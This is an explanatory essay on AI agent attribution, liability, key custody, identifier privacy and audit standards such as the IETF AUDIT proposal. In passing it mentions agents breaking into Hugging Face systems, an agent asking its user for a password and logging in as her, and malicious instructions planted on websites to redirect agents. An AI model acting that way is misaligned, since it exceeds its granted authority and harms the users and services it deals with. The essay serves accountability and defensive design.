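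The risk determines what the firm has to prove. Using two different models offers some protection against a model's mistakes. If the risk is a dishonest vendor, different companies should control the approving agents, and the agents' attesters should not answer to the same owner.

Category claims can prove that two approvals came from different agents without naming either agent. A payment service could require one approval from an agent run by the firm and another from one run by its bank. As long as no agent can belong to both classes, the approvals must come from different agents. An anonymous credential can do something similar within one class. If both agents compute their pseudonyms for the payment service from the same base, different pseudonyms show that the approvals came from different secrets. But an issuer that gives one agent two secrets defeats this check, just as an attester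 that gives one agent two names defeats a check that compares names.

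## Who answers for an action, and what naming agents reveals

Suppose the two agents Priya's firm uses to check large payments both approve a fraudulent invoice for €12,000. Their credentials may prove that they were different agents from different companies, but the firm mostly wants to know who will cover the loss. Nobody can recover the money from the agents because, as Chan and colleagues point out, they are not legal entities, so somebody has to connect their actions to a person or company.

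Assigning responsibility for an AI agent's action involves three separate findings: which agent acted (attribution), who permitted the action and within what limits (authority), and who must answer for it, for instance by paying compensation (liability).

### From an agent to somebody who can pay

According to Flanagan, liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent that does anything consequential. One of her examples is an agent that books a trip and exceeds her budget. The booking site's log might name the agent, and the agent's token might show that she allowed it to make bookings. Neither would include the budget unless someone had written it into the permission. Even with the budget on record, the parties' contracts and the law would determine whether she, the agent's vendor or the booking site should bear the extra cost.

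The law is not very settled either. Biometric Update reports on a panel at the 2026 Authenticate conference where Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer, said that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. Another speaker, Frances Zelazny of the identity company Prove, objected that cards are only weakly tied to a person's identity. A large body of law covers delegation, but it was written with estate agents and other human representatives in mind.

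An agent's name therefore settles only attribution. To connect attribution to liability, Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's licence plate, which a registry links to a responsible person. Identity binding could be useful even if the identified person or company is only partly to blame. If an employee's agent causes harm, for example, the employee might share responsibility with the manager who reviewed the agent's actions and with their employer.

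If an agent logs in to a bank under its user's account, the bank already knows who the user is. On many other services, the account leads only to a pseudonym. Chan and colleagues note that there is no comparable system for agents that deal directly with each other, or for an insurer that has agreed to cover an agent's mistakes.

### A known company with unnamed agents

Imagine a furniture maker that receives an order from an agent for €20,000 of made-to-measure desks. The buyer never pays. Consider two credentials that the agent might have presented:

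- "Run 5520 of Courier", with a valid signature from an attester whose owner nobody can trace.
- "A purchasing agent of Harrow Ltd", with a valid signature from Harrow, which has agreed to honour its agents' orders up to €50,000. Harrow runs 300 such agents.

Courier's credential is an identity attestation that picks out one agent (N = 1), but the furniture maker has nobody to bill. Harrow's is a category attestation that could refer to any of 300 agents (N = 300), all belonging to one company. The furniture maker can claim the €20,000 from Harrow without learning which agent placed the order.

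For compensation, the number of agents that could have acted matters less than the number of parties that could be responsible. A category credential can narrow the responsible parties to one, even when many agents could have acted. This works only if Harrow has accepted responsibility or the law assigns it to Harrow. Harrow must also be able to pay, which its signature doesn't guarantee, since a company with no assets could sign for any number of agents.

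Harrow still needs to know which agent it was. It may want to find the employee who gave the instruction or stop an agent that a malicious document has misled. If it blames a fault in the vendor's software, it will need the record of that run to recover its money from the vendor. But Harrow can keep the agents' names in its own logs without sending them to the furniture maker.

This arrangement suits companies better than individuals. If Priya's personal agent belonged to the category "agents of Priya", the category would name her. To avoid that, an insurer or platform would have to answer for the agent in her place, perhaps by covering purchases by all its customers' agents up to some limit. It would then want to know which customers caused the losses.

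Developers are working on parts of this. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* describes x401, a protocol from the company Proof that lets a service request proof of who authorised an agent. It also describes the Legal Context Protocol, introduced by the American Arbitration Association with a group of technology companies, which is meant to establish a transaction's terms, its governing law and how to settle a dispute. That protocol leaves it to other systems to establish who acted. Both descriptions come from the developers' own announcements, and it is too early to know whether the records would satisfy a court.

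### When the platform holds the keys

NIST's concern with non-repudiation, meaning proof that survives a later denial, is easy to understand in payments and health care. If a bank pays €9,000 on Priya's instruction and she denies giving it, one of them has to bear the loss. If a clinic sends a patient's records to an insurer at her agent's request and she denies asking, the clinic can't take the information back.

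A digital signature proves only that somebody used a particular private key. In the worked example in McGuinness's Agent Instance Profile (individual draft, version 00, July 2026, expiring 5 January 2027), the platform's control plane gives the run its key and signs the evidence vouching for the run. If the control plane kept a copy of the key, it could sign requests in the run's name, and so could an employee or intruder with access to that copy. The evidence and the request would both have valid signatures, so the relying party could not tell that the run had never made the request.

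The signature may still be good evidence against the platform's operator, because the operator controlled the key. It is much weaker evidence against Priya, because in a dispute over whether she ordered a payment, the vendor would be relying on a signature that its own systems could have produced.

Moving the key changes who could have signed:

| Where the key is | Who could have signed the payment |
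|---|---|
| On the vendor's platform | The run, the vendor's software or staff, or an intruder on the platform |
| On Priya's laptop, where the agent runs | The agent, Priya, or any program that can reach the key |
| On a separate device that Priya unlocks for each payment | Priya, or somebody who can unlock her device |

NIST warns that people often run agents under their own user accounts, which lets the agent impersonate them and undermines non-repudiation. An agent might also ask Priya for her password in the middle of a task and then log in as her. In either case, the bank would see her genuine credentials.

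A separate device gives better evidence, particularly if its signature covers the payee and the amount as well as the login. At the Authenticate conference, Dominic Forrest of the biometrics company iProov raised the problem of an agent presenting a valid passkey (a cryptographic replacement for a password) when nobody has verified what its user intended. Zelazny proposed binding a biometric to the account to address weak identity evidence, but a fingerprint that unlocks a session in the morning is not evidence that Priya wanted a particular payment in the afternoon. Both speakers work for companies that sell identity checks.

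NIST's objection about careless approvals applies even to a signature on the exact payment. If an agent asks Priya to approve forty things a day, the bank can show that her device approved the 37th, but not that she read it.

### What the operator's records can do

In July 2026, AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and investigators later counted the agents that had taken part. To do so, they needed records that distinguished one agent's actions from another's. An operator can keep such records for its own agents even if their tokens do not name them, so the count alone does not show that names in tokens would have helped the investigators.

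The other incident was unauthorised access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The operator reported it to the government in September. An operator's report can connect an incident to a responsible company without any agent credential, but only after the operator has noticed the incident and decided to report it, which took about three months here. A credential that identified the operator could make that connection at once if the agent presented it, but an agent that enters a system without permission may present no credential, or somebody else's.

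These cases suggest that attribution depends heavily on who has the logs. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can search its own records for the agent and whoever launched it. Organisations under shared rules can agree beforehand to keep compatible records and answer each other's questions. A website on the open internet has no such agreement with an unknown agent's operator, so evidence in the credential itself is more useful to it.

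### Three errands

The same evidence can expose the person behind the agent. Flanagan worries that services could combine what they learn from different agents and link it to one person. She points out that agents may reveal more than web browsing does, because a request can contain the user's purpose and constraints. Her example is a user who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays below a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

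Suppose Priya gives her personal agent three errands. It asks a health site how to carry insulin on a plane, buys a ticket to Dublin from an airline and searches a job board for accounting jobs there. The airline needs her name, but the health site and the job board don't.

| The agent presents | Health site | Airline | Job board | What the services can link by credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One global identifier | 7f3a | 7f3a | 7f3a | All the visits |
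| A different identifier for each service | a81c | c204 | e55b | Repeat visits to the same service |
| An unlinkable proof of membership | "Accepted agent" | "Accepted agent" | "Accepted agent" | Nothing |

With the global identifier, the airline's record links Priya's name to the other two records. Anyone who obtained all three logs, such as a data broker, could infer that Priya probably has diabetes and is thinking of leaving her job, even though no single service needed to know both.

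If the agent visits each of the three services ten times, there are 30 visits and 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs of visits. A global identifier links every pair. A separate identifier for each service links only visits to the same service, which is 45 pairs per service and 135 in total, while an unlinkable proof links none.

Separate identifiers seem the best compromise for most errands, because the job board can still count an agent's searches or block the agent. With unlinkable proofs, the job board couldn't even keep a saved search unless the agent logged in.

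If the platform invents the separate identifiers and keeps a table of them, anyone who obtains the table can link all the visits. No table is needed if the agent computes each pseudonym from a secret and the service's name. Neither method hides anything from the platform that runs the agent, since it handles all three errands.

Other details can undo the protection. Suppose the job board receives 600 agent visits an hour, and the agent goes there within a minute of buying the ticket. The airline and the job board could narrow the candidates to about ten by time alone, and probably only one of those is looking for jobs in Dublin. Using the same payment card or email address at both sites would make the agent even easier to identify.

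### How long a name should last

McGuinness's instance identifier works like the global identifier in the table, but only until the run ends. He would have platforms end a run when its task or session ends. If Priya's platform starts a new run for each errand, the three services receive three different names. If one run covers her whole evening's session, they all receive the same name, even if the platform retires it at midnight.

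Shorter lifetimes weaken any limit or block that depends on the name, because each new run starts with no history. Investigators are less affected, because they can still trace each run if the attester records which user it served.

Naming the agent may not be the main problem, though, because the sub claim in a delegated token already identifies the principal. If the health site, the airline and the job board all received "priya" there, they could link her errands without any agent identifier. To protect her, an authorisation server would have to give each service a different sub value and a different run identifier in the act claim, since the services could use either one to link her errands if it stayed the same.

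Claims about an agent's software, like other category claims, can help to single out the agent. McGuinness warns that they reveal the platform, the model and its version, and indirectly how often the vendor upgrades. He therefore lets the authorisation server pass on only the details its policy requires.

Like advertisers and employers, attackers could misuse this information. Chan and colleagues point out that a leaked log of an agent's activity could help attackers choose valuable targets. If the log showed which websites an agent visited often, an attacker could plant malicious instructions on one of them for the agent to find.

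### Who may unmask an agent

Under recoverable anonymity, Priya's agent stays anonymous to the services it uses, but somebody can identify it if it causes serious harm. In a group signature scheme, that person holds an opening key. In simpler arrangements, a trusted intermediary keeps a table matching pseudonyms to names. Chan and colleagues suggest such an intermediary for identity information and compare it to an internet provider that identifies a customer for a criminal investigation. They leave open who should be able to request that information and under what conditions.

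The agent's vendor is the easiest choice, because it already has the records. But it may have a reason to refuse a request if the investigation could show that its product was at fault, or to agree too readily if a large customer asks. The authorisation server's operator has the same problem when it is also the vendor. An independent body would have less at stake, but it would need funding, and its collection of identities would be a valuable target for thieves.

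Splitting the power reduces the risk from any one holder. Suppose three organisations each hold part of the opening key, and each has a 5% chance of approving an improper request and a 10% chance of being unavailable for a proper one. (These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the organisations act independently.)

| Who must take part | Improper request succeeds | Proper request fails because holders are unavailable |
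|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 5% | 10% |
| Any two of the three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27.1% |

Requiring any two of the three holders is better on both counts than relying on one. The advantage shrinks if the three usually follow the same legal advice, or if one government can order all of them to comply.

The grounds for opening a signature are harder to get right than the number of holders. "Suspected theft of data" would cover an intruder who copied Priya's invoices, but also an employee whose agent sent a regulator documents about her company's fraud, since the company could describe her as a data thief. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity, or even the threat of it, could discourage whistleblowing and expose people to doxxing, the publication of private details about them. An automated service that opened signatures on request could not weigh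 the employee's reasons against the company's complaint, as a court could.

Rules would limit the harm if they required the holders to open one signature at a time instead of identifying every member of a group, let outsiders inspect a record of each request, and tell the person afterwards unless a court forbids it. These rules can't restore her anonymity if the holders have made a mistake.

The holders could also reveal less. Opening a signature might identify run 0412, but the victim of a fraud needs a company to pay. If the credential already shows which company is responsible, as Harrow's does, the victim can claim compensation without having anybody unmasked, and the operator would look up the run in its own records. Opening would then be necessary mainly for crimes and for cases in which the operator denied responsibility or could not pay, so there would be fewer requests that could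 be abused. The employee with the documents would gain little from this if the operator were her own employer.

### The AUDIT proposal

Some IETF participants want to standardise the records that connect an action with its authority. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session in May to form a working group on this, noting that existing logs and authorisation systems each capture part of what happened. When an agent's work crosses several organisations, there is no standard way to find out who initiated an action, under what authority, and how the permissions changed along the way.

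The proposal's two main parts are a common format for audit records and a piece of context attached to the agent's requests. The context travels in a web header, and possibly in OAuth tokens, so that an auditor can match records from different organisations. For Priya's flight, the agent's platform, the airline and the payment company would each write a record, and an auditor could tell from the shared context that all three belonged to the same purchase.

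*Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) adds two safeguards for the records. Remote attestation would supply evidence of where a record came from, and a receipt from a transparency service would prevent anyone from later denying that the record existed. These would make it harder for a vendor to withdraw an embarrassing record after a dispute began, but a false record could also have a genuine receipt. The document is an individual draft (version 00, May 2026, due to expire on 19 November 2026).

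The IETF declined the May request on 6 July but held a session on AUDIT at its San Francisco meeting in November. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions. It scheduled short talks on use cases and on the difference between logging and auditing, followed by half an hour of open discussion of the group's scope and charter. The session was therefore about whether and how to define the problem, and the header and record format remain proposals.

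The architecture talk also covered privacy, which will be difficult for this design because *Agent Auditing Architecture* is meant to let an auditor reconstruct the whole chain from the user's intent to the agent's action. That chain would help Flanagan prove that she had set a budget for her trip, but for Priya's flight it might include the interview and the insulin. If the context stayed the same for a whole evening's errands, it would also link the health site, the airline and the job board, as a global identifier does. A new context for each errand would prevent that link. The airline could also receive only a reference to Priya's instruction, while her platform kept the text until a dispute required it.
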